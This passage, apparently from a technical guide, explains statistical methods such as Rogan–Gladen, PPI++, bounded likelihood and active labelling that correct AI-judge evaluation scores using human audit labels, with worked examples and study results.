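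For pass/fail grading, the weight depends on how much more often people mark passed answers right than failed ones. They marked 92.3% of the passed answers right (144 of 156) and 36.4% of the failed ones (16 of 44), so each extra pass in place of a fail is worth about 0.56 of a right answer. Dividing by 1.1 gives a weight of 0.51. If the annotator is uninformative, passed and failed answers are equally likely to be right, so the weight is zero and PPI++ uses only the human labels. If the annotator passes wrong answers more often than right ones, the weight is negative, which effectively reverses the annotator's verdicts.

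*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives another way to reach the same figure, without a weight. Across all 2,200 answers, the annotator passed 1,756 and failed 444. Counting each pass as 0.923 of a right answer and each fail as 0.364 gives 1,782 right answers, or 81.0%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the weight in simulations with 10,000 unlabelled items and three levels of noise in the predictions. PPI++ behaved like ordinary PPI when the noise was low and like using the human labels alone when it was high. At the middle level, its intervals were clearly narrower than those from either method.

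### Why the corrected figures differ

The annotator's pass rate is 2 points higher on the new answers than on the audit set, and the methods differ in how much they adjust the score for that rise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimator also fits the PPI++ formula, with a weight of 1/J. Each estimate is therefore the 80% pass rate from human labels plus some multiple of those 2 points.

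| Method | Weight | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0 | 80.0% | 5.5 points |
| PPI++ | 0.51 | 81.0% | 4.6 points |
| PPI | 1 | 82.0% | 5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 83.3% | 8.1 points |

If the audit set is a random sample of the same answers, chance alone often produces a gap larger than 2 points, because the gap's standard error is about 3 points. Rogan–Gladen still adjusts the estimate as if the gap were real, and a real 2-point change in this annotator's pass rate would require a 3.3-point change in the true rate. PPI++ adjusts the estimate only as far as the annotator's verdicts predict people's verdicts. With large random samples, all four methods converge to the same answer, so the reason to prefer PPI++ here is its narrower margin of error.

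Suppose instead that the new answers really are better, with 90% of them right, and that the annotator's error rates are unchanged, so it passes 84%. Rogan–Gladen then gives 90%, PPI gives 86%, PPI++ with the same weight gives 83%, and the audit labels alone still give 80%. Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of shift by fixing the true rate at 50% on the test answers and varying it from 25% to 75% on the audit set, and found that only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout.

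An annotator's error rates often differ between the models it scores, so reusing old error rates for a new model, a practice called shared calibration, can make the correction wrong. PPI++ avoids this problem if people can label a random sample of the answers being scored.

### Intervals and the division of labels

An interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimate has to allow for errors in three measured quantities: the observed pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Writing θ for the true pass rate, Lee and colleagues use

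$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{\text{obs}(1-\text{obs})}{N} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{n_{\text{wrong}}} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{n_{\text{right}}}\right]$$

where *N* is the number of new answers, and the other two counts are the wrong and right answers in the audit set. In the example, uncertainty about sensitivity accounts for 63% of the variance, specificity for 24% and the new answers for only 13%. Running the annotator on more answers would barely narrow the interval.

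For small audit sets, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind each measured error rate before calculating the interval, and adjust the pass rate similarly. The interval for the example then runs from 75% to 92%. They tested the method on a simulated annotator with these same error rates, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 audit labels. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the bias was small.

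Lee and colleagues also ask how an evaluator should divide a fixed number of labels between right and wrong answers. Their rule for the shortest interval is

$$\frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{right}}} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\text{obs}} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{spec}}{1-\text{sens}}}$$

They start with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind to estimate the error rates, then apply the rule to the rest. With an observed rate of 80%, the rule gives about 60 wrong answers and 140 right ones. The margin is 8.2 points, compared with 9.0 for an equal split. The random sample in the example, with 40 wrong and 160 right, has a slightly smaller margin of 8.1 points, because the rule assumes error rates close to zero and this annotator passes 30% of wrong answers.

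An audit balanced between right and wrong answers can make the corrected score less precise, even though it measures specificity better. This model gives few wrong answers, so errors in specificity have less effect on its score. Balancing the audit is also difficult in practice because nobody knows which answers are wrong until people have read them. If the evaluator chooses the mix of right and wrong answers, Rogan–Gladen still works, but PPI, PPI++ and the plain human average need reweighting.

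Rogan–Gladen can be less precise than ignoring the annotator, as it is here. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when it is more precise than using the same number of human labels alone. For an annotator with equal sensitivity and specificity and unlimited new answers to grade, J must be at least 0.71 when the true rate is 50%, 0.78 when it is 80%, and 0.86 when it is 90%. None of the seven annotators they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers.

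### Rogan–Gladen when J is near zero

When J is small, a large change in the true pass rate produces only a small change in the observed one. Rogan–Gladen magnifies that small change and the sampling noise equally. The next table varies the quality of an annotator with equal sensitivity and specificity, while keeping the 200 audit labels, the 2,000 new answers and a true rate of 80%.

| J | Rogan–Gladen weight | Rogan–Gladen margin | PPI++ weight | PPI++ margin |
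|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 5.7 points | 0.60 | 4.0 points |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 9.8 points | 0.40 | 4.8 points |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 17 points | 0.25 | 5.3 points |
| 0.2 | 5 | 36 points | 0.12 | 5.5 points |
| 0.1 | 10 | 72 points | 0.06 | 5.5 points |

As J falls toward zero, the PPI++ weight does too, leaving PPI++ with the 5.5-point margin of the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen weight goes to infinity, which widens the Rogan–Gladen interval until it covers almost any score. Rogan–Gladen is even less reliable than its margin at the bottom of the table suggests, because the evaluator also has to estimate J. With a true J of 0.1, the audit would measure a negative J about one time in eight, and the formula would then turn a higher observed pass rate into a lower estimate.

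*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* includes a real example. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B checked the reasoning in Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was right on 76.6% of the test questions. The annotators' measured J on its answers was 0.09 and 0.18, and the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from 0% to 100% with both. PPI++ gave estimates of about 80%, with intervals roughly 10 points wide that included the true rate.

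PPI++ did less well when the study compared Gemma with Qwen 2.5 7B on the same questions. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points, but with labels for both models on the full audit set, PPI++ estimated it at 13 to 14 points, and the intervals excluded the true value. With annotators this weak on Gemma's answers, the PPI++ estimate depends mostly on the audit labels, so an unlucky draw of audit questions may explain much of the error. The result comes from a single split of the questions into audit and test sets, so it can't show how often such an error would occur.

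### Which method is most precise

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, for pass/fail grading with large random samples, no standard estimator has a smaller variance than PPI++ with the best weight. Ordinary PPI has the next smallest variance, and Rogan–Gladen has the largest unless the annotator is perfect. Rogan–Gladen does worse because it uses the human labels on the audit set only to measure error rates, even though those labels also provide much direct information about the true pass rate.

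The paper then simulated 2,000 answers with 20, 100 or 200 human labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. At a J of 0.2, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased with only 20 human labels, because the error from dividing by a noisy estimate of J does not average out in a small sample.

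A test on real votes gave the same order. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged Chatbot Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and each of three rivals, with 414 to 494 comparisons per rival. The researchers used a random 10% of the human votes for the audit and repeated the split 1,000 times. The nominal 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Average width of interval | How often it contained the true win rate |
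|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 points | Close to 90% |
| PPI | 35–44 points | Somewhat above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points | 100% |

The raw annotator score was not as reliable. Its interval never contained the true win rate in several cases, and contained it almost every time in one, where the annotator's errors happened to offset each other.

The paper doesn't compare these methods with human votes alone. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 votes in each audit would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than PPI++ gives. The annotators' J ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46, so their labels added little information, and estimating the weight from so few votes adds uncertainty. An evaluator should also calculate the human-only interval, and drop the correction if it doesn't make the interval narrower.

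### Ratings and flexible corrections

On a rating scale, a single weight may not be enough. Suppose answers that the annotator rates 1, 2 and 3 receive average human scores of 1, 2 and 9. The human average rises by one point between ratings 1 and 2 and by seven between 2 and 3, but PPI++ gives both steps the same weight. Its estimate remains unbiased but doesn't use all the information in the annotator's ratings.

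An evaluator can instead replace each annotator rating with the average human score for that rating, then correct for any remaining bias. In simulations of this kind, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found that PPI, PPI++ and the flexible method all produced intervals with the right coverage. The flexible method produced the narrowest intervals when the relationship between ratings and human scores was curved, and all three methods' intervals were equally wide when it was straight.

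A flexible curve can overfit the audit set. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares annotators' ratings with those of workers, points out that fitting such a curve and measuring its bias on the same labels makes the measured bias exactly zero, even if the curve is wrong on other data.

Cross-fitting avoids testing the curve on the same labels used to fit it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* divides the labelled tasks into five groups and fits the curve five times, leaving out one group each time. It measures the bias on each group with the curve fitted without that group, and applies the average of the five curves to the unlabelled answers. It keeps all ratings of a task in the same group so that no curve is fitted to near-duplicates of the labels used to test it.

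### Putting bounds on the error rates

Maximum likelihood is another way to combine the two sets of labels. It finds the values of the true pass rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed verdicts most probable. With large samples it is as precise as PPI++, and in the running example it also gives 81.0%.

When human labels are scarce, the fit can settle on implausible error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit how far it can move them. Their method has three steps:

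1. Use the audit set to calculate a range for each of the annotator's two error rates. The default is a 75% credible interval, meaning a range that contains the rate with 75% probability, if every value was equally likely before the audit.
2. Find the most probable combination of true pass rate and error rates, but only allow error rates within those ranges.
3. Report the true pass rate from that combination.

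For the running audit, the ranges are about 0.87 to 0.92 for sensitivity and 0.61 to 0.77 for specificity. The ordinary fit gives 0.91 and 0.68, which are within these ranges, so the bounds don't change the estimate of 81.0%.

The bounds would change the estimate if the annotator had passed 86% of the new answers. The ordinary fit would attribute part of the rise to the annotator being more lenient than it was in the audit. It would put sensitivity at 0.94, specificity at 0.59 and the true rate at 84.1%. The bounds rule out that much leniency, so the constrained fit would attribute more of the rise to the model and give about 86.0%. Rogan–Gladen, which fixes both error rates at their audited values, would give 93.3%.

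The bounds reduce variance but add some bias. Shen and colleagues show that if the evaluator fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, the variance shrinks as data accumulates but the bias doesn't. Such a fit can therefore be more accurate than the alternative when labels are few but less accurate when there are many. When most answers are right, misjudging how often the annotator fails right answers distorts the score more than misjudging how often it passes wrong ones. Intervals based on the audit partly avoid the problem, because they are wide when there are few labels and narrow as more are added.

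On real data, the gains were modest. Shen and colleagues estimated the error rate of a toxic-comment classifier and the share of unsafe answers from a chatbot. The method cut mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar estimators, which makes the typical error about 5% smaller. Grouping answers by the annotator's confidence and fitting each group separately cut mean squared error by up to 23% on the comments and by more than 30% on the chatbot's answers when labels were scarce. A 30% cut makes the typical error about 16% smaller.

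The method currently handles only pass/fail grading. It also uses the audit labels twice, to set the bounds and to fit the model, and the theory doesn't cover this reuse. PPI++ is therefore the safer choice when a valid confidence interval matters more than the smallest average error.

### Correcting pairwise preferences

When people or annotators compare answers in pairs, evaluators often turn the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model a strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends on the difference:

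$$P(\text{B beats A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\text{strength}_A - \text{strength}_B}}$$

Two models with equal strengths each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a model whose strength is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance. The evaluator finds the strengths by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the strengths give a low probability to the observed preferences. If those preferences come from an annotator that favours one model's style, that model's strength will be too high.

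Boyeau and colleagues correct the loss in the way that PPI++ corrects an average:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{people, audit}} + \lambda \times (\text{loss}_{\text{annotator, new}} - \text{loss}_{\text{annotator, audit}})$$

The corrected strengths are those that minimise this combined loss. The last term removes the annotator's preferences on the audited comparisons, which also have human preferences. A bias that is equally common in both sets therefore cancels on average.

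With only two models, this is the same as correcting a win rate. Suppose people prefer B in 60% of the audited comparisons, while the annotator prefers B in 66% of the same comparisons and 68% of the new ones. With a weight of 0.5, the corrected win rate is 60% + 0.5 × 2 points = 61%, which gives B a lead of 0.45 in strength. The annotator's raw 68% would give B a lead of 0.75.

The combined loss is useful because it handles many models at once. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so 200 human labels provide about one per pair, far too few to correct each win rate separately. The Bradley–Terry fit can pool labels across pairs because every comparison involving a model is evidence of its strength.

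Boyeau and colleagues tested this on about 16,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among 20 models, with GPT-4o-mini as the annotator. They gave PPI++ only a small random share of the human votes and averaged the results over 250 random draws. PPI++ estimated the models' strengths more accurately than those human votes alone, and its intervals were narrower but still had the right coverage. Its rankings also correlated better with those from the full set of votes.

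The correction doesn't test whether the Bradley–Terry model is suitable. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can describe their preferences, however accurately the evaluator estimates the strengths.

### What the guarantees require

PPI and PPI++ need an audit set that represents the answers being scored. Boyeau and colleagues warn that the methods' confidence intervals may no longer be valid if people label a non-random selection, or if the labelled and unlabelled answers come from different populations. The evaluator can correct for non-random selection by reweighting, but only if the selection rule is known. If people skipped the longest answers without the evaluator knowing, and the annotator model is most lenient on those, the measured bias will be too small and the evaluator won't be able to tell from the corrected score.

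The audit also needs enough labels, because most of the formulas above are approximations for large samples. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that its formulas matched simulations closely except below about 20 labels. For pass/fail grading, even 20 may be too few. If the true pass rate is 90%, there is a 12% chance that all 20 audited answers will be right. The covariance is then zero, so PPI++ gives the annotator's grades no weight and estimates a pass rate of 100% with a standard margin of error of zero.

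Resampling the data doesn't solve this, since every resample of 20 right answers contains only right answers. In Arawjo's simulations of ordinary pass/fail scores, nominal 95% intervals from resampling contained the true rate only 69% of the time with 15 items, 80% with 30 and 91% with 100. Wilson intervals stayed close to 95% at every size, so they are a better choice for the human-only figure.

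A small audit also weakens the guarantee that PPI++ never does worse than human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) questions this guarantee because the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same few labels, even if the annotator has graded an unlimited number of answers. For normally distributed scores, a standard regression calculation shows that PPI++ beats the human average only if the correlation between annotator and human is above 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. The annotator in the running example has a correlation of 0.58, well above both, but a weak annotator may fall below the threshold when the audit set is tiny.

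Finally, the human labels have to measure the right thing. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human verdicts are the truth and that people either agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements. Every method in this section estimates the verdict the human labelers would give, which may differ from the correct one.

Suppose a model answers 70% of technical questions correctly, and the people in the audit accept a quarter of its wrong answers because they sound convincing. People then pass 77.5% of the answers. A perfect annotator would pass exactly 70%, so it would appear 7.5 points too strict in the audit, and PPI would wrongly raise the model's score from 70% to 77.5%. PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen would also give 77.5%. Labels from more people who make the same mistake would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

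## How many human labels an annotator can save

Every correction method needs some human labels, so an annotator's practical value depends on how many of them it can replace. The sample efficiency factor measures this. A factor of 1.5 means that 200 human labels plus the annotator's grades give a score as precise as 300 human labels alone.

### The ceiling set by correlation

Suppose people label *n* answers and the evaluator ignores the annotator. The variance of the average human score is *V*/*n*, where *V* is the variance of human verdicts from one answer to the next. PPI++, which weights the annotator's grades by their usefulness, removes the part of *V* that those grades predict. That part is *ρ*², the squared correlation between the annotator's scores and people's. With unlimited answers for the annotator to grade, the variance falls to *V*(1 − *ρ*²)/*n*, so the factor is

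$$\frac{V/n}{V(1-\rho^2)/n} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

For pass/fail grading, the squared correlation follows from Youden's J, the true pass rate θ and the observed pass rate:

$$\rho^2 = J^2 \times \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{\text{obs}(1-\text{obs})}$$

In the running example, this is 0.36 × 0.16 / 0.1716 = 0.34, so the factor is about 1.5. With the annotator, 200 human labels are worth at most about 301 without it.

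A limited supply of unlabelled answers lowers the factor, because *ρ*² is then multiplied by *N*/(*N* + *n*), where *N* is the number of unlabelled answers. With 2,000 unlabelled answers, the 200 labels are equivalent to about 288. Grading a million more answers would add the equivalent of only 13 labels.

The factor rises slowly at first, then steeply as the squared correlation approaches 1. An annotator needs a squared correlation of 0.5 to replace half the human labels and 0.9 to replace nine in ten. If the model being evaluated is right 80% of the time, an annotator with equal sensitivity and specificity would have to agree with people on about 98% of answers to reach 0.9.

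The next table keeps the annotator's error rates fixed and varies the evaluated model.

| Evaluated model is right | Agreement | Squared correlation | Highest factor | 200 labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.38 | 1.6 | 320 |
| 80% | 86% | 0.34 | 1.5 | 301 |
| 90% | 88% | 0.24 | 1.3 | 264 |
| 95% | 89% | 0.15 | 1.2 | 236 |

The annotator saves fewer labels as the model being evaluated improves, even though it agrees with people more often. When the model is right 80% of the time, 36% of the answers the annotator fails are actually right. At 95%, the figure is 73%, so a fail is a much less reliable guide to what a person would decide.

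Dorner and colleagues prove that this ceiling applies to any unbiased estimator that treats the scores as black boxes, not only PPI++, when grading is pass/fail and the human labels are a random sample. They also prove that the squared correlation can't exceed the size of J, so an annotator with a J of 0.2 has a factor of at most 1.25.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that an annotator saves any human labels. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and an annotator marks a random 90% of its answers correct. The annotator agrees with people 82% of the time and has no bias on average, but its labels are uncorrelated with theirs. It saves no human labels, because the evaluator doesn't know that the bias is zero and needs as many labels to measure it as to measure the model's score directly.

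### Why the best models get at most a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues prove in their main theorem that the squared correlation is at most 0.5 when the annotator's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. No unbiased method can then more than double the effective number of human labels. In the table above, the theorem applies to the models that are right 90% and 95% of the time.

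A short calculation shows where the limit comes from.

1. An annotator that passed everything would have an agreement rate equal to the model's score. If the real annotator's agreement is no higher than that, its fails do at least as much harm as good, so at least half the answers it fails are right.
2. Since overall agreement is at least 50%, at least half the answers it passes must be right too.
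3. In a group where a share *r* of the answers is right, the variance of human verdicts is *r*(1 − *r*). When *r* is at least a half, this is at least half the share of wrong answers.
4. Across both groups, the variance that the annotator leaves unexplained is therefore at least (1 − θ)/2. The total variance is θ(1 − θ), so the factor is at most 2θ, which is always below 2.

For a model that is right on 90 of 100 answers, the limit is 1.8. An annotator would reach it by failing all 10 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. Every answer it passed would be right, but only half of the answers it failed would be wrong.

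The theorem matters most when grading an answer is about as hard as producing one, because the annotator's agreement rate then reflects its own ability at the task. Developers face this situation when they test a new model that outperforms every available annotator. The saving can also be far below the limit. In the two-answer case where grading reversed the ranking, the evaluated model was right wherever the annotator was right, and Dorner and colleagues show that the factor in such a case is at most 1.125. If the annotator is right on 84 questions in 100 and the model on 94, using the annotator with 200 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 201 human labels would give alone.

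An annotator that reports a probability gives more information than one that only marks answers right or wrong, but a similar limit applies. The evaluator first recalibrates the probabilities, so that 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are right. The theorem then uses the average probability the annotator gives to the human verdict in place of the agreement rate. If that average is no higher than the evaluated model's score, the factor for PPI++ is again at most 2. If the annotator's error rate by this measure is half the evaluated model's, the limit rises to 4.

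### Tests of the limit

Dorner and colleagues calculated the highest possible factor on real benchmarks. On MMLU, with the annotator again grading answers against its own, the factor was below 2, often well below, except when the strongest models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 graded Llama 3 70B, a weaker model.

On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the annotator and the experts' majority vote as the reference, the factor came close to 2 for some chatbots but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the factor stayed below 2 even when the strongest model tested graded the weakest.

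Using probabilities helped consistently. With Llama 3.1 405B as the annotator on MMLU, the factor slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the annotator. It stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the annotator, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker.

These models are old, but the limit depends on how the annotator compares with the evaluated model, and annotators and evaluated models have both improved since. A 2026 annotator can save many labels when evaluating a 2024 model but few when evaluating its own successor.

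### When an annotator can save more

The clearest exception is a task where grading is much easier than answering, such as when the annotator has a reference solution or can run tests. Suppose such an annotator has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.95 on a model that is right 90% of the time. Its agreement rate is 97.7%, well above the model's score, and its factor is about 4.5, so 200 human labels would be worth almost 900.

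A specialised grader can also exceed the limit if it has plenty of training data. A strong general model can exceed it too when grading a much weaker model, which is useful to companies that deploy small models to save money.

Stratified sampling, which divides the questions into groups and samples each separately, can also help, though less, because an annotator that is weaker than the evaluated model overall may be stronger on some subjects. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 graded the stronger Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the savings factor was below 2 in every subject. When they graded GPT-4, it exceeded 2 in six subjects with Claude as the annotator and in one with Llama.

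### How good the annotator has to be

Boyeau and colleagues measured the gain from PPI++ in three settings, each time comparing it with human or experimental labels alone.

| What they evaluated | Annotator | Gain in effective labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet | Each classifier's own confidence | About 50% |
| Seven models that predict the effects of protein mutations | VESPA, another protein model | About 50% |
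| The same protein models | CARP, a mediocre protein model | 10% |
| Twenty chatbots on Chatbot Arena | Several language models | 20–35% |

A 50% gain corresponds to a squared correlation of about 0.33 under the ceiling formula, and a 10% gain to 0.09. The Chatbot Arena gains correspond to squared correlations between 0.17 and 0.26. In the protein experiment, ordinary PPI did worse than using the laboratory measurements alone, even with VESPA.

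A modest gain in labels can still greatly improve a ranking. On the protein task with 1,000 labels, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was about five times as high with PPI++ as without it. The researchers counted models with overlapping intervals as tied, so slightly narrower intervals could separate many pairs.

As a rule of thumb based on simulations of significance tests, Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, where the factor averaged 1.57 and never fell below 1.36. For pass/fail labels, 0.4 corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6. At a squared correlation of 0.6, the factor was about 2.3. He considers an annotator not worth using below 0.2, or a kappa of about 0.43, because the factor at that level was as low as 1.06.

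*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) is more permissive. It argues that even a modest squared correlation reduces the number of human reviews needed, and gives a formula for the reduction. The two positions are compatible, since a 10% saving is real but may not justify the work of setting up the annotator.

The audit may be too small to apply either threshold confidently. In the running example, the squared correlation of 0.34 falls between Arawjo's two thresholds, but with 200 labels its true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5. The factor could therefore be anywhere between 1.2 and 2. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition for the correction itself, but 30 labels are too few to reliably distinguish a useful annotator from a poor one.

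### A guarantee for small samples

PPI++ is guaranteed to do no worse than human labels alone only when samples are large. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) introduces R-AutoEval+, a method for deciding whether a model's error rate is below a target. The method limits the chance of approving a model that misses the target, at any sample size.

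The method treats the decision as a series of bets. Suppose the target is an error rate of 20%, and the evaluator will accept a 10% chance of approving a model that misses it. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each human-labelled answer. A right answer multiplies the money by 1.125, and a wrong one halves it. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average, and if the model is worse, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance of turning $1 into $10 is at most 10%, so the evaluator approves the model when the money reaches $10. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, this would typically take about 63 labels.

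R-AutoEval+ adds the annotator as follows:

1. For each human-labelled answer, the annotator grades that answer and several unlabelled ones. The evaluator combines these grades with the human label in the same way as PPI++.
2. The evaluator does this with several fixed weights, from 0 (ignore the annotator) to 1 (ordinary PPI), and gives each weight its own gambler and an equal share of the starting money.
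3. Each gambler's winnings determine how much that weight counts in later rounds, so the method comes to rely on the weights that have worked best.
4. The evaluator approves the model when the combined money reaches the threshold.

In a simulation with annotators that were right 99%, 90% and 70% of the time, the method assigned them weights of about 0.9, 0.5 and 0.

The limit on wrong approvals holds however inaccurate the annotator is, provided the labelled and unlabelled answers are random draws from the same population. The guarantee about saving labels is weaker. Park and colleagues prove that the method needs no more human labels than human-only testing or ordinary PPI, but only when the evaluator demands a sufficiently small chance of error. This is because the method splits its starting money among several gamblers. If $1 is split evenly among ten, the best gambler may have to multiply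 their share by 100 before the total reaches $10, which could double the number of labels. With a threshold of $1 million, the same split would add at most about 17%.

Park and colleagues used the method to find the smallest compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that lost no more than 10% of its performance on trivia questions. With 100 to 300 human-labelled examples, the method found smaller models than human-only testing did when the annotator was accurate, and matched human-only testing when heavy compression had made the annotator poor. Choosing by raw annotator scores led to losses above 10%. They also applied the method to choosing prompts and to deciding how long a model should reason.

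### Sending people the uncertain answers

So far people have labelled a random sample. If the annotator's mistakes are concentrated in answers where it is unsure, people can label more of those answers. Suppose an annotator grades 5,000 answers and its only mistakes are passing wrong answers. It does this on 2% of the 4,000 answers where it is confident and 25% of the 1,000 where it is unsure, or 330 answers (6.6%) in total. It passes 85% of answers, so the true pass rate is 78.4%.

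The evaluator has a budget for 800 human labels and gives each confident answer a 10% chance of selection and each uncertain one a 40% chance. On average, people label 400 of each kind and find 8 mistakes among the confident answers and 100 among the uncertain ones. Treating these as a random sample would give an annotator bias of 108/800 = 13.5 points and a corrected score of 71.5%, which is far too low.

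As in any oversampled audit, the evaluator has to reweight, dividing each mistake by the chance that people would see it: 8/0.1 + 100/0.4 = 330, which is 6.6% of the answers and gives the correct score of 78.4%. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use an estimator of this kind, in which each answer contributes

$$\text{annotator's score} + \frac{\text{human score} - \text{annotator's score}}{\text{chance of selection}}$$

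The second term is zero if nobody labelled the answer. The estimate is unbiased only if every answer has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for labelling.

| How people's 800 labels are used | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Random sample, no annotator | 2.9 points |
| Random sample, with the annotator | 2.0 points |
| More labels for uncertain answers, with the annotator | 1.7 points |

A random sample would need about 1,160 labels to match the last row. The advantage depends on how well the annotator can identify the items it is likely to get wrong. If its mistakes were equally common in both groups, the uneven sample would be less precise than a random one.

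Labelling only the least certain answers is unsafe. Confident answers then have no chance of selection, so people would never see the 80 mistakes among them, and no reweighting could account for those mistakes. *Large Language Model Hacking* tested this approach and another that selects answers in proportion to their predicted error. The second approach mixed in 10% uniform sampling, which keeps every answer's chance of selection above zero.

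Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that variance is lowest when an answer's chance of being selected for human labelling is proportional to the square root of the annotator's expected squared error on it, with people always labelling the most uncertain answers. An answer with a 25% chance of being wrong would therefore be about 3.5 times as likely to be selected as one with a 2% chance. A small chance of selection is risky because a mistake found in an answer that had a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 mistakes.

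In a test on Chatbot Arena, the method estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 with a typical error of 5 points, using 40% of the usual budget. The expensive labels came from repeated gradings by Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the test measured how well a small model can replace a larger one, and the saving on human labels could differ. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, combining human and annotator labels helped, but choosing uncertain answers for human labeling was little better than choosing at random at the best rate. The annotator's stated uncertainty varied too little and was often inaccurate. With perfect knowledge of where the annotator erred, the gain would often have been much larger.

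A panel's agreement is also an imperfect sign that a label is right, because its members can make the same mistake. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, built a risk score that needs no human labels. It combines the panel's uncertainty, how far each annotator departs from what the others predict, and how much the verdict changes when the answers are swapped or the rubric changes. On MMLU, the panel's majority vote was wrong on 23% of items overall but only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On Chatbot Arena the figures were 34% and 20%, so the low-risk half still contained more than a quarter of the errors.

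Evaluators can also get some of this benefit without an annotator, by grouping the evaluated model's answers by its own confidence. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions from 200 labels. Sampling each confidence group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.46 points. A simple random sample would give about 2.8 points, so grouping reduced the error about as much as adding roughly a quarter more labels would. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.56 points, because it used too many labels on small groups.

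*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines adaptive selection with intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. Its simulations use three annotators, 10,000 items and a target of 2,000 human labels.

### Whether the annotator pays for itself

The annotator saves money only if the human labels it replaces cost more than its own grades. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the share of answers that people should label at random. With the annotator's grades weighted as in PPI++, the rule becomes

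$$\text{share to label} = \sqrt{\frac{c_A}{c_H} \times \frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2}}$$

where *c*<sub>A</sub> is the cost of collecting and grading one more answer and *c*<sub>H</sub> is the cost of a human label. At that share, the cost relative to using people alone, for the same precision, is

$$\text{relative cost} = \left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \sqrt{\rho^2 \times \frac{c_A}{c_H}}\right)^2$$

The annotator is worth using if this value is below 1. The formula doesn't include the precision the evaluator wants, so that precision affects the total cost but not which method is cheaper.

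| Squared correlation | Saving if a grade costs 0.5% of a human label | Saving if it costs 5% | Annotator saves nothing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | None | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 1% | 5.6% |
| 0.34 | 27% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 25% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 58% | 38% |

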